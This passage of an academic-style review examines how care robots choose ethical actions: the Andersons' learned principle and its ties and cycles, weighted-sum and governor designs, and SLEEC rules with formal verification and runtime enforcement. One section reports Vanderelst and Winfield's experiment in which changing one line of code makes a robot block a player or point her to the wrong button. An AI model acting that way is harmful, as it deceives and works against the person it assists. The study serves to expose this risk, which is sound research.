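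A tie between two actions whose rows differ shows that nobody has entered a judgement on the pair, not that an ethicist judged them equally good. If an ethicist prefers one action, the learning procedure treats the reversed pair as a negative case, and if an ethicist judges the actions equal, it treats both directions as negative. Either way, a principle consistent with its training cases cannot produce a tie.

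Some ties arise without any conflict between duties. Suppose two actions are identical except that one is a point better on readiness. Clause 5 ranks the better action at least as high as the worse one, as it should. But it also allows a loss of one point on readiness, so it ranks the worse action at least as high as the better one, and the two tie. The published principle produces this tie because no training case required a higher minimum for readiness in that clause. Anderson and Anderson called answers about untested cases provisional because of this kind of problem. The ethicist could remove the tie by entering one more case.

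### Pairs that no clause ranks

In other pairs, neither action satisfies any clause of the principle when compared with the other. The most important of these pairs involve the duties to do good for the patient and to respect her autonomy, which conflict when she refuses a medicine that would only make her more comfortable.

One action can be better on good and another better on autonomy, each by 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, while the two are equal on the other five duties. Of these 16 possible conflicts, the ten clauses settle only the four in which the advantage on good is one point, and clause 3 settles those in favour of autonomy. In the other twelve, no clause applies in either direction. The five clauses that permit any loss of autonomy all require a gain on harm, commitments, interaction or immobility, so an advantage on good never justifies such a loss by itself, however large.

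The twelve unranked conflicts include two cases that the Andersons' ethicist had already decided. When she taught GenEth the medication dilemma through a dialogue, she wanted the robot to stay silent about a medicine of small benefit and to notify someone about one that would end debilitating symptoms. By her scores, with every other duty equal, notifying is better on good by 2 points in the first case and 4 in the second, and worse on autonomy by 2 points in both. The value-driven robot's ten clauses settle neither case when applied to these scores, although the principle GenEth learned from that dialogue settles both.

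This is not necessarily a fault in the robot, because its list of actions does not include "do not notify" and its ethicist scored notifying differently when she prepared the examples for the decision tree. But it does show that a principle learned for one list of actions and duties may not transfer to another, even when the same ethicist judges both and the patient's situation is the same.

Software must still handle two actions that the principle leaves unranked. A sorting routine will usually treat them as equal and keep them in their original order. The argumentation method of Liao and colleagues instead gives each action an argument in its favour, provided the action satisfies at least one duty, and neither argument attacks the other. If no other actions are available, the method would accept both and so recommend doing both at once.

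### One point in the action matrix

The choice is also sensitive to the duty values. In the refused-medicine example, warning the woman ranks above notifying an overseer only because it is one point better on autonomy. Both score 1 for harm, which means "some" on the scale of Liao and colleagues, where 2 means "much".

If notifying scored 2 for harm, which would be reasonable since an overseer can come to the flat and a warning may achieve nothing, it would be one point better than warning on harm and one point worse on autonomy. That satisfies clause 7, and no clause favours the warning, so the robot would call the overseer after her first refusal, even though the clauses are unchanged. The robot would still notify the overseer if warning scored +2 for autonomy, because clause 7 sets no limit on the loss of autonomy.

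Giving "notify" one extra point on each of the other duties in turn has these effects:

| Extra point for "notify" | Result |
|---|---|
| Commitments | "Notify" ranks first, by clause 8 |
| Readiness | "Warn" stays first |
| Harm | "Notify" ranks first, by clauses 7 and 10 |
| Good | "Warn" stays first |
| Interaction | "Notify" ranks first, by clause 6 |
| Autonomy | The two actions tie |
| Immobility | No clause ranks either action above the other |

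After five of the seven changes, the warning is no longer the single best action. A five-step scale cannot express small differences in judgement, so two careful ethicists, or the same ethicist on two occasions, can easily differ by one point.

In the limiting case, one action has a value of 2 on every duty and the other five have −2. That action then satisfies all ten clauses against each of the others. A suitable matrix can therefore put any of the six actions first, so the principle alone, without duty values, does not rule out any of them.

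### Sorting needs transitivity

A relation is transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. A sorting routine relies on transitivity because it does not compare every pair. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues left open whether the relationships between duties are transitive, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for choosing inductive logic programming. By 2013 Anderson and Anderson were asserting that the relation defined by a principle is transitive and can therefore sort a list of actions. They repeated the claim in 2015.

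Nothing in GenEth's learning procedure guarantees transitivity. The procedure checks clauses against pairs of actions, while transitivity is a condition on triples, so completeness and consistency, in the machine-learning sense, do not guarantee it either.

Three actions that score 0, 1 and 2 for readiness and are equal on everything else show that the relation is not transitive. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first because clause 5 does not allow a loss of two points. The failure is mild here, since the worst action still cannot be ranked alone at the top.

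The clauses also allow something more serious. The following calculation appears in none of the published papers, but it uses only the ten clauses and ordinary duty values. Consider three actions:

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

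X gets an inactive patient moving and does her some good but allows some harm. Y prevents the harm at some cost to her good and leaves her where she is. Z gets her moving while neglecting to interact with her. The differentials are:

| Comparison | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility | Clauses satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X minus Y | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
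| Y minus Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| Z minus X | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 7, 10 |

The principle ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Reversing the signs in any of the three rows satisfies no clause, so these preferences are strict. Whichever action the robot takes, the principle ranks another available action above it.

The cycle comes from clauses that each look defensible alone but weigh the same duties differently. Under clause 2, a one-point gain on immobility outweighs any amount of harm, provided that interaction and autonomy do not suffer. Under clause 10, a gain on harm outweighs the loss of a point on immobility, provided that the action is at most one point worse on good. Clause 2 makes X preferable to Y, but does not make Z preferable to Y, because Z is worse than Y on interaction. Clause 10 makes Y preferable to Z, but not to X, because Y is two points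 worse than X on good.

Anderson and colleagues note that the principle can serve as the comparison relation for sorting actions. If the principle produces a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the robot's choice depends on the order in which the programmer listed the actions. Suppose the sorting routine takes the actions one at a time and moves each one up until it reaches an action it does not beat. The list X, Y, Z leaves X on top. The list Y, Z, X leaves Y on top, and the list Z, X, Y leaves Z on top.

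A cycle would also break the equivalence that Liao and colleagues prove between sorting and argument. Their proof assumes that the first action in a sorted list ranks at least as high as every other action, which is false in a cycle. The argumentation method would accept none of the three actions. Defending X against Z, for example, would require accepting Y, which X defeats.

No published source shows that the decision tree can produce these three rows together in one situation, so the cycle, though a defect of the principle, may never occur in the robot. Anyone with the decision tree could check, because ten true-or-false perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations and six actions form 20 triples, which gives at most 20,480 triples to examine. A computer could also list every tie and unranked pair in the same matrices.

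Adding up weighted scores would have ruled out cycles, because any ranking by a single number is transitive. Clauses can handle cases that no set of weights can, because they allow the same loss to count differently depending on what accompanies it, but this flexibility also makes cycles possible.

### What designers fix outside the principle

Several things that shape the robot's behaviour lie outside the ten clauses:

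- **The action list.** The principle can rank only the actions that designers supply. Because it compares two rows at a time, adding an action never changes how two others compare. It can still change which action comes first, and adding Z to a list of X and Y would turn a clear choice into a cycle.
- **The perceptions.** Two situations that differ in a way none of the ten perceptions records are the same situation to the robot.
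- **The decision tree.** It supplies every duty value, and one point can reverse the choice between a warning and a call to the overseer.
- **Movements and words.** The principle selects a goal but not the steps that carry it out.

The list should also include how ties are handled and, whenever it determines the result, the order in which the software stores the actions.

On the selection reading of "completely determined by an ethical principle", the principle picks the action once somebody has supplied the possible actions and their values. This holds for the matrices that the Andersons and Liao have published, because each has a single best action. It does not hold for every matrix that the scale permits, and whether it holds for every matrix the robot can generate is still unknown. Ties for best action result from gaps in the training cases, not from judgements that the actions are ethically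 equal. A defender therefore cannot reasonably weaken the claim to say that the principle determines behaviour except where actions are ethically equal.

The valuation reading, on which the principle also fixes the duty values, is false. The decision tree sets those values, and with suitable training examples it can rank any action first. "An ethical principle" could instead be shorthand for the clauses and the tree together, since both derive from the same ethicist's judgement. The claim would then be that her judgement, as generalised by two learning programs, determines the choice. That is more accurate, but it loses much of the appeal of a short rule that anyone can read. The whole-behaviour reading is also false, by the Andersons' own account of how the robot carries out its goals.

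### The argument from agreed cases

The Andersons' case for their method rests on three premises and does not depend on the word "completely". The first premise is that ethicists agree about enough cases of the kind a care robot will meet. The second is that what they agree about generalises to cases they have not considered. The third, which is mostly implicit, is that treating a person in care well consists in choosing the right actions. If all three are true, the method is sound, and the remedy for gaps like those above is more training cases.

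Anderson and Anderson defend the first premise by arguing that ethics looks more divided than it is because people discuss disputed questions more than settled ones, much as the news covers disasters more than stories in which things go well. In 2015 they added that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. One reason to believe this is that a robot has no family to feed or career to protect, so many of the hardest questions about what a person may keep for herself do not arise.

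Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that agreement among ethicists, even where it exists, is a poor foundation. An intuition is not an argument, and experimental philosophers have found that morally irrelevant cues influence people's intuitions. Hooker and Kim also claim that professional ethicists do no better than other people. Their support for that claim is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite is about whether ethicists behave as their beliefs require, not about the quality of their intuitions.

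GenEth's check for contradictions offers some protection against mistaken verdicts. However, if an irrelevant cue swayed one of the ethicist's verdicts and she resolved the resulting contradiction by adding a duty or widening a scale, the mistake would become a permanent part of the principle.

Hooker and Kim's second objection, which concerns autonomy, misdescribes the method as adding scores together. They imagine a company that sends a manager to prison on false evidence to please thousands of shareholders. They argue that the Andersons would have to give the violation of her autonomy a huge negative score, say −10,001, to offset the benefit to ten thousand people, but a tiny one if there were a single shareholder. The clauses do not add scores in this way. In MedEthEx, an action with an advantage of 3 on autonomy is preferred whatever the benefits of the alternative. A similar objection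 does succeed against the value-driven robot. Clause 7 allows the greatest possible loss of autonomy for the sake of preventing a little more harm, so long as commitments, good and immobility stay within their limits. An ethicist who wanted firmer protection would have to enter cases that raise the clause's minimum for autonomy.

Hooker and Kim propose to do without intuitions. They treat an action as following from reasons of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The action is permissible only if the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. An ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for something important fails this test, since the city would crack down if all drivers did so. But he passes if he describes his reason as being late for a meeting with his boss in heavy traffic, because that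 combination is rare. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true to the agent's reasoning. The robot's designer would face a similar choice, since the reason for calling an overseer might be that a patient missed a dose, or that she missed a dose of a heart drug. The designer can use logic to test either rule, but someone first has to decide which one states the reason, and the principle does not settle that.

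### When ethicists do not agree

The Andersons would keep robots out of disputed matters, but they state this position in two ways that are not equivalent. One is that it would be unwise to let autonomous systems function in a domain where ethicists cannot reach a consensus. The other, in their 2015 paper, is that machines should not make decisions where there is no consensus.

Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may face situations in which it must choose, and that not choosing is itself a choice. This is a weak objection to the first version, because if nobody installs the robot, a person does the job with whatever judgement she has. It is a much stronger objection to the second, because a robot already in the woman's kitchen cannot withdraw from a disputed decision. It may wait or call someone, but either choice has consequences for the woman, and whether it should call someone is the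 question in dispute. The Andersons' first program did not have this difficulty because, as Anderson and colleagues pointed out in 2006, a system that only gives advice can pass a hard decision to its user.

Restricting robots to domains where people agree on what is right also assumes that the cases within each domain are alike. Reminding people to take medicine includes both easy and disputed cases, and the same patient's case can change from one kind to the other in an afternoon.

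The formal gaps could be of some use. When two leading actions tie or no clause ranks them, the software could detect that the case falls outside what it learned from the ethicist and refer the decision to a person. The robot would still lack a warning for the cases that matter most. A clause often ranks the actions clearly in an untested case, and the ranking does not show whether an ethicist has ever considered such a case or whether ethicists would agree about it.

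### Whether agreed cases generalise

The second premise conflicts with moral particularism, the view that right action does not depend on general principles. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a feature which is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I learn that you stole the book from a library.

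Each clause of the principle consists only of minimums, so raising an action's value on a duty can never lower its rank. More interaction with the patient therefore either counts in an action's favour or makes no difference. Yet a woman who has just heard that her sister has died may want to be left alone, and the robot's company could then be the reason it is wrong to approach her.

The best reply to particularism is that exceptions can themselves follow rules. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts as a reason. The decision tree can do this for the robot. If the robot had a perception for recent bereavement, the tree could score approaching the patient as a violation of autonomy or as a harm, without any change to the clauses. This keeps the principle but moves the difficult judgement into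 the duty values, so particularism is a weaker objection to the clauses than to the hope that they contain the ethics.

John McDowell goes further in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), arguing that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. However carefully we wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. On his view, a good carer's ability to see what matters in a situation is not a hidden set of rules. The Andersons can accept part of this, since Anderson and colleagues expect new cases to expose errors. They follow the philosopher John Rawls in moving back and forth between cases and principles, a process that on McDowell's view need never end.

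A stronger defence of the robot is that its world is finite. Ten true-or-false perceptions give at most 1,024 situations, and anyone could write the right action for each in a table, so any behaviour over them can be codified. But the objection then applies to the perceptions themselves. "Refused medication" covers a woman who has weighed the side effects, one who is frightened by a rumour and one who wants to finish her soup. A good carer would respond to each differently, but the table allows only one response. McDowell's argument gives reason to doubt that any one entry could be right for everyone it covers, though not that such a table could be written. Adding perceptions would reduce the doubt about the entries without removing it.

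### Whether care is a matter of choosing actions

The third premise conflicts with care ethics. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto describes care as a continuing practice with four moral elements: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person receives the care. Responsiveness means that an act of care is unfinished until the carer has taken in its effect on the other person. A robot could select the right action every time and still lack this, for example if it only recorded a refusal when the woman turned her face away from its reminder.

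Aimee van Wynsberghe applied Tronto's elements to the design of robots in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013). She starts with a particular practice, such as lifting a patient in a hospital, and considers how a proposed robot would change the relationships within it. A machine that lifts patients without a nurse and a device that a nurse wears to lift them may accomplish the same task, but only the wearable device keeps the nurse in contact with the patient. *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of slides on this approach, recommends starting from values central to the care tradition and studying them in context as well as in theory. The care values it takes from the World Health Organization include patient satisfaction, human dignity and psychological well-being, none of which is a separate duty for the value-driven robot.

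A defender of the Andersons could answer by enlarging the action list. "Remind" could become "remind quietly from the bedside when no visitors are present", and the ethicist could add a duty of dignity that distinguishes it from other ways of reminding. GenEth can take new duties, so the method allows this. But the list grows quickly. With three distances, two tones of voice and a choice between speaking privately and in company, each action has 12 versions, so six actions become 72 and 15 pairs of actions become 2,556. The ethicist would also have to supply duty values for all 72 actions in each situation.

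Even then, the reply covers only the manner of single acts, while responsiveness extends over time. A carer may notice on Tuesday that the woman disliked Monday's reminder and speak to her differently from then on. No ranking of Monday's options includes that change. Designers could add a perception for "disliked the last reminder", but they would first have to anticipate that this was worth noticing.

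A more modest defence is that the robot does not have to provide all of a person's care. In the Andersons' imagined facility, it assists human staff, who can supply the attention and responsiveness that Tronto describes, so it needs only to choose well among a few tasks. This defence is plausible for a facility with nurses in the next room. It is less plausible for a woman who lives alone and whose care worker reads the log a few times a week, because on some days the robot's reminders may be the only care she receives.

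## Rules that constrain a care robot, and what automated checking proves

The Andersons' robot ranks all its available actions by one learned principle. Other designers add up scores, let the robot act freely until somebody's dignity is at risk, or predict what each action will lead to. Others write SLEEC rules, which are default responses with stated exceptions. A computer can check these rules before anyone builds the robot.

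### A weighted sum of moral principles

The program that Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues describe in *Moral Coppélia* gives each action a single score for morality. For every principle, it multiplies a number for how far the action serves the principle by the weight of that principle, and then adds up the results:

Morality(action) = Σ (how far the action serves the principle × weight of the principle)

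The principles, from least to most important, are justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. The program prefers actions with higher scores, so its ranking can never be circular. However, with the Andersons' early duty values, no set of positive weights gave the right answer for both the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic and the cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy.

Pontier and colleagues keep the weights but calculate autonomy from its parts, each running from 0 to 1:

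Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference, calculated as a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity.

Suppose the religious patient scores 0.9 on information, cognitive functioning and reflection, which gives him a positive autonomy of 0.73. The cancer patient scores the same except for 0.3 on information, which gives him 0.24. The same interference then takes three times as much autonomy from the religious patient. In the Andersons' scores, the antibiotic case involves twice as much harm and benefit as the chemotherapy case, so some weights let the sum give both answers whenever one patient's positive autonomy is more than twice the other's.

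Because the three parts are multiplied, a woman with mild memory loss who scores 0.7 on each has a positive autonomy of only 0.34, so her refusal of a tablet counts for about a third of what it would if she scored 1 on each. A man with advanced dementia might score 0 for reflection. His autonomy would then be 0 whatever the robot did, so even filming him in the bathroom would not lower it, and only the other principles would protect him. Pontier and colleagues want to allow some restrictions, such as limiting a patient's freedom during rehabilitation so that he can reflect better later, but the formula contains no time limit.

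The researchers report that the program reproduces the verdicts of medical ethicists and of judges in health cases. The full version also simulates emotion and personality. They fitted it to half the data from an experiment with 153 participants, then used it to forecast criminal decisions in the other half. This model is useful for predicting what people do, which is a different aim from choosing what a care robot should do.

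### A governor between patient and carer

An ethical governor can leave most of a robot's behaviour unchanged. According to Nallur, researchers first built rule-based governors with formal logic in 2006. Two years later, the roboticist Ronald Arkin presented a design that included a governor to make autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war. Jaeeun Shim and Arkin later adapted the governor to care in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2017).

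The patients have Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the muscles of the face. A patient may feel grateful or hurt without his face showing it, and his carer may take this for indifference. The robot sits with the two of them and watches for signs, such as a raised voice, that one of them is losing dignity. When the signs match a rule, the robot intervenes, for instance by suggesting that they calm down. Otherwise it stays out of the conversation.

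This governor protects the way the two people talk about the man's medicine, which the value-driven robot's seven duties do not cover. It does not rank actions or decide whether he should take the medicine, but it does need thresholds, and Parkinson's disease makes them hard to set. Many patients speak softly because of the illness, so a quiet voice could mean that the man is withdrawing or could just be a symptom.

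### Predicting outcomes, and the shell game

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield's robot has an extra layer of software that generates possible actions, simulates the results of each action and scores those results. It has no list of duties to compare. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), they tested how much the robot's behaviour depends on the scoring.

The test imitates a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two Nao robots, each 60 cm tall, stood in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two marked positions that served as buttons. One Nao played the human, who did not know which button was correct, and the other was her assistant, which did. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It inferred the player's goal from her walking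 direction and predicted that she would go to whichever button it pointed to.

The score for the player depended only on *d*, the distance in metres between her predicted final position and the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and standing a metre away from it scores more than 0.99. The assistant calculated a score for itself in the same way. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code, which determined the score that counted:

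| Score used | When the player heads for the correct button | When she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | The robot does nothing | It points to the correct button and she switches |
| The robot's own | It goes to the correct button and blocks her | It goes to the correct button and lets her lose |
| The player's, with a minus sign | It points to the wrong button and she switches | It does nothing |

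The robot predicts equally well in all three versions, and it can use the same knowledge to help the player or to make her lose. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that manufacturers, careless users or hackers could corrupt an ethical robot so easily that building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots may be unwise. Nallur makes a similar point about their earlier robot, noting that a typing error could reverse its priorities.

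The demonstration is sound, but it also applies to other designs. The value-driven robot would take the worst action every time if its list were sorted in the opposite order. A dishonest programmer can also make a robot withhold medicine even if it has no explicit ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that explicit ethics makes a robot an easier target because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules. That concentration also makes the robot easier to inspect.

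In care, the prediction that the player always follows advice may matter more than the minus sign. A medicine robot that used this prediction would expect the next reminder to work, however many had failed, so nothing would prompt it to call anyone. The experiment could not expose this error because the second Nao was programmed to obey.

### From a norm to a rule with exceptions

SLEEC rules are named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for turning such norms into instructions for a particular robot. A norm like dignity applies almost everywhere but determines very little about what a robot should do. In adult care, it might mean addressing a resident as "Rabbi" if he prefers that, letting a woman make her own tea, or helping someone put on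 religious clothing.

The method has five stages. The designers, together with the people the robot will affect, identify the relevant principles. They connect the principles to things the robot can do and write preliminary rules. Then they look for concerns that those rules raise, resolve conflicts between them where possible, and refine the rules by adding exceptions. Townsend and colleagues think discussion makes the result more legitimate, but they do not claim it will end every disagreement, and they think people may have to live with some moral conflicts. The Andersons' method, by contrast, generalises from the verdicts of one ethicist.

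A principle often needs a stand-in that the robot can detect. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use assent as a stand-in for a person's autonomy and connect it to the robot's speech recognition. A rule can then refer to a true-or-false value called "humanAssents".

The standard example concerns curtains. A resident asks the robot to open them, and respect for her wishes favours doing so at once, but she may not be dressed. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, write the rule like this:

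- **When** the user asks for the curtains to be opened, **then** open them,
- **unless** the user is undressed, **in which case** refuse and explain why,
- **unless** the user is distressed, **in which case** warn the user and open the curtains.

The request is the trigger and opening the curtains is the default response. Each "unless" introduces an exception, which philosophers call a defeater. The order of the exceptions expresses the ethical judgement that her privacy outweighs her request, and her distress outweighs her privacy. A nurse can read this rule and object to it much more easily than a table of ten clauses and seven duties.

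A rule of this form can be ambiguous. For the medication dilemma, it could be "When a dose is missed, remind the woman again, unless she refuses, in which case log the refusal, unless missing the dose is dangerous, in which case tell the carer." If missing the dose is dangerous but the woman has not refused because she is unconscious, the rule can be read in two ways. The robot reminds her again if the danger exception applies only when she refuses, but tells the carer if the last exception that holds always takes priority.

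Published work contains both readings. Calinescu and colleagues let the outermost exception determine the outcome. The logical formula of Casadei and colleagues also requires every earlier exception to hold, although in explaining it they describe the active exception as the last one whose condition holds. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, replace "unless" with explicit "if" and "else" steps to remove the ambiguity. The choice hardly matters for the curtains, but it could determine whether anyone comes to a patient who cannot answer.

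### Finding faults in the rules before building the robot

People from different professions write SLEEC rules, and their rules can clash in ways that none of them notices. A checker is a program that searches the situations covered by a set of rules for such faults. Calinescu and colleagues describe two checking methods that complement each other. One translates the rules into a mathematical language for events in time and compares them in pairs. The other translates the whole set into logic. Between them they can find four kinds of fault:

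- **Conflict:** no robot could always obey all the rules.
- **Redundancy:** obeying one rule already guarantees obeying another.
- **Insufficiency:** the rules permit something that people have listed as undesirable.
- **Over-restrictiveness:** the rules prevent something that the robot is there to do.

Their example is a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, which helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The researchers chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer centre in Barcelona. Two of its rules concern emergencies. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When a person is on the floor, it must call support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call support for four minutes.

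Suppose the woman falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call before the end of the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the end of the fourth, so the checker reports a conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This works because a ban that has already begun when the alarm sounds will always end before the smoke rule's two-minute deadline.

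The repair also weakens her refusal, which now binds the robot for one minute instead of four, even when nothing is burning. After that minute, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The designers could instead have kept the four minutes and let a smoke alarm override her refusal. Calinescu and colleagues include such an override when they describe how the finished robot should run. Either repair removes the conflict, but a woman who has slipped, is unhurt and does not want an ambulance would have good reason to prefer the second.

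The other checking method shows that the fall rule is over-restrictive. An unconscious woman cannot assent, so the rule as first written forbids the robot to call for help for the person who most needs it. A careful group of people could easily have missed this serious fault. Under the repaired rule, the robot respects a refusal only if the user is responsive, so it needs a way to detect responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

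Conflicts can also arise when a person changes her mind. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when her new consent settings take effect. The new settings forbid the tracking but the monitoring goal requires it, so the controller deadlocks. The checker traces the deadlock to two rules, but people must still decide whether her consent or the monitoring should give way.

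A checker can only look for the harms and purposes that somebody has entered. If nobody lists "the user is frightened by the robot" as undesirable, the checker will not report that the rules permit it. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient, and quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what to do in every conceivable circumstance.

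### Checking that the robot's design obeys the rules

Good rules are useful only if the robot follows them. To check this, engineers can write a formal model of the robot's control software and have a checker search it for any sequence of events that breaks a rule. If there is one, the checker prints it.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a design flaw: the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker finds a sequence in which the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to obtain her assent and call for help, so the call comes after five minutes, although the rule allows four. Ordinary testing would reveal the flaw only if somebody happened to test a fall during that task.

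If the checker finds no such sequence, it has proved that the model obeys the rules in every case the model contains, which no number of tests could do. The proof applies to the robot only as far as the model matches it. Tools can generate code from a verified model, which reduces the risk of errors in translating the model into code, but a blocked wheel or a lost network connection can still delay the call. Nallur raises a similar limit for an autonomous aircraft, where model checking assumed a single context that the designers had foreseen.

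### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

In April 2026, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues published *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, which puts SLEEC rules into a working control system. They imagine a rehabilitation centre where a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes follow a strict diet and exercise programme. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends to the robot.

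Nine rules with 23 responses govern the robot. Some apply only at mealtimes or during training, while others apply at any time, such as a rule against sharing a patient's medical data without consent. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why he has to wait. If his glucose is low, the robot instead gives him an approved snack and tells the nurse.

The enforcing software is separate from the software that runs the robot's normal tasks. It works in a loop:

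1. A monitor turns sensor data into true-or-false conditions. For example, "too warm" means a room temperature of at least 26 °C.
2. An enforcer passes the conditions to an executable model of the rules, which returns the required responses.
3. An executor translates those responses into tasks, and the robot performs them in place of whatever it had planned.

Because the rules are in a separate model, staff could replace them without reprogramming the robot.

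Only some parts of the evaluation used hardware. In the main test, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions. The test program ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, and the enforcing software ran on a separate workstation. The researchers simulated the robot's perceptions and actions. The enforcing software returned the expected response in all 750 cases, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. This delay is negligible for a robot that reminds people to eat.

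A speed test used 110 artificial sets of rules, with 5,500 cases in all. The largest set had 60 rules with 20 responses each. The time to evaluate the model grew roughly with the square of the total number of responses, but stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets with about 300 responses. Speed is therefore unlikely to limit the method in care.

Finally, they demonstrated one of the nine rules on ARI, a humanoid robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics. The rule includes a one-minute rest, but the prototype did not yet implement time limits. No patient took part in any of the tests. The study shows that the software works on real computers and can trigger actions on the robot, but not how the robot would behave in a rehabilitation centre.

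The rule demonstrated on ARI is a good test of what 750 correct answers mean:

- **If** the patient is not exercising, **then** show the next exercise after one minute,
- **unless** she did fewer repetitions than expected, **in which case** encourage her,
- **unless** she has already been encouraged, **in which case** ask on the screen how she wants to go on,
- **unless** the exercises have caused her physical problems, **in which case** tell her that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

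The software applies an exception only if all the earlier ones also hold, so the robot first encourages a patient who stops early because her knee hurts. If she completes every repetition but hurts her knee on the last one, the robot shows her the next exercise. When a patient has stopped and has a physical problem, the middle two conditions can combine in four ways, and only one of them brings the nurse.

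De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order as proportionate because it helps the robot distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They add that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems. That leaves moderate problems, such as a strained knee, and a patient with one would probably not consider encouragement proportionate.

Another rule seems to contain an obvious mistake. It applies when a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. The robot should ask whether it may keep the door open, but the published table adds an exception that it should do nothing if permission was not asked. The word "not" probably doesn't belong there. Nobody has asked at the start, so the robot does nothing and the session never begins.

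The 750 tests could not reveal either problem because the researchers derived the expected responses from the same rules, so a robot that encourages a woman with an injured knee passes. De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that their system effectively enforces ethical principles, but the tests support only the narrower claim that it correctly enforces these rules.

The researchers' evidence about the rules themselves comes from interviews with four academics, who had all published on SLEEC methods and worked in areas related to computer science. The academics found the rules generally clear and correct and suggested improvements, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. They disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects autonomy or merely follows the law. The researchers did not interview patients or nurses, who might have noticed the problem with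 the knee.

### When the words in a rule are vague

All these methods take the conditions in a rule as given. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) sets out a general pattern for rules in which each condition is typically a true-or-false statement about what the sensors detect. But sensors do not supply "undressed" or "distressed" as true-or-false values.

Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to let a robot judge whether its user is dressed. The user scores kinds of clothing by how dressed they make her feel. The robot adds up the scores for what she is wearing and compares the total with a threshold she has chosen. In their example, a dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, a woman in a nightgown or in a T-shirt and trousers is dressed, but a woman in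 a T-shirt and socks is not. Only the highest score in each category counts, so a second pair of socks does not raise the total.

This lets the resident herself say what "dressed" means to her. Distress is harder to detect. Assadi and Inverardi infer it from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate, and for a 40-year-old they class a heart rate between 90 and 153 as medium. But a woman weeping quietly in her chair may have ordinary readings, and one who has just climbed the stairs may have unusual readings without being distressed.

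A rule that has passed every check can still fail if the robot is wrong about whether the rule's conditions are met. The repaired rule for falls bars the robot for one minute from calling anyone if the user is responsive and does not agree to a call. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for the user's, it will treat an unconscious woman as someone who has refused help. From then on the rule never obliges it to call anyone, even though the proofs that the rules are consistent and that the program obeys them still hold.

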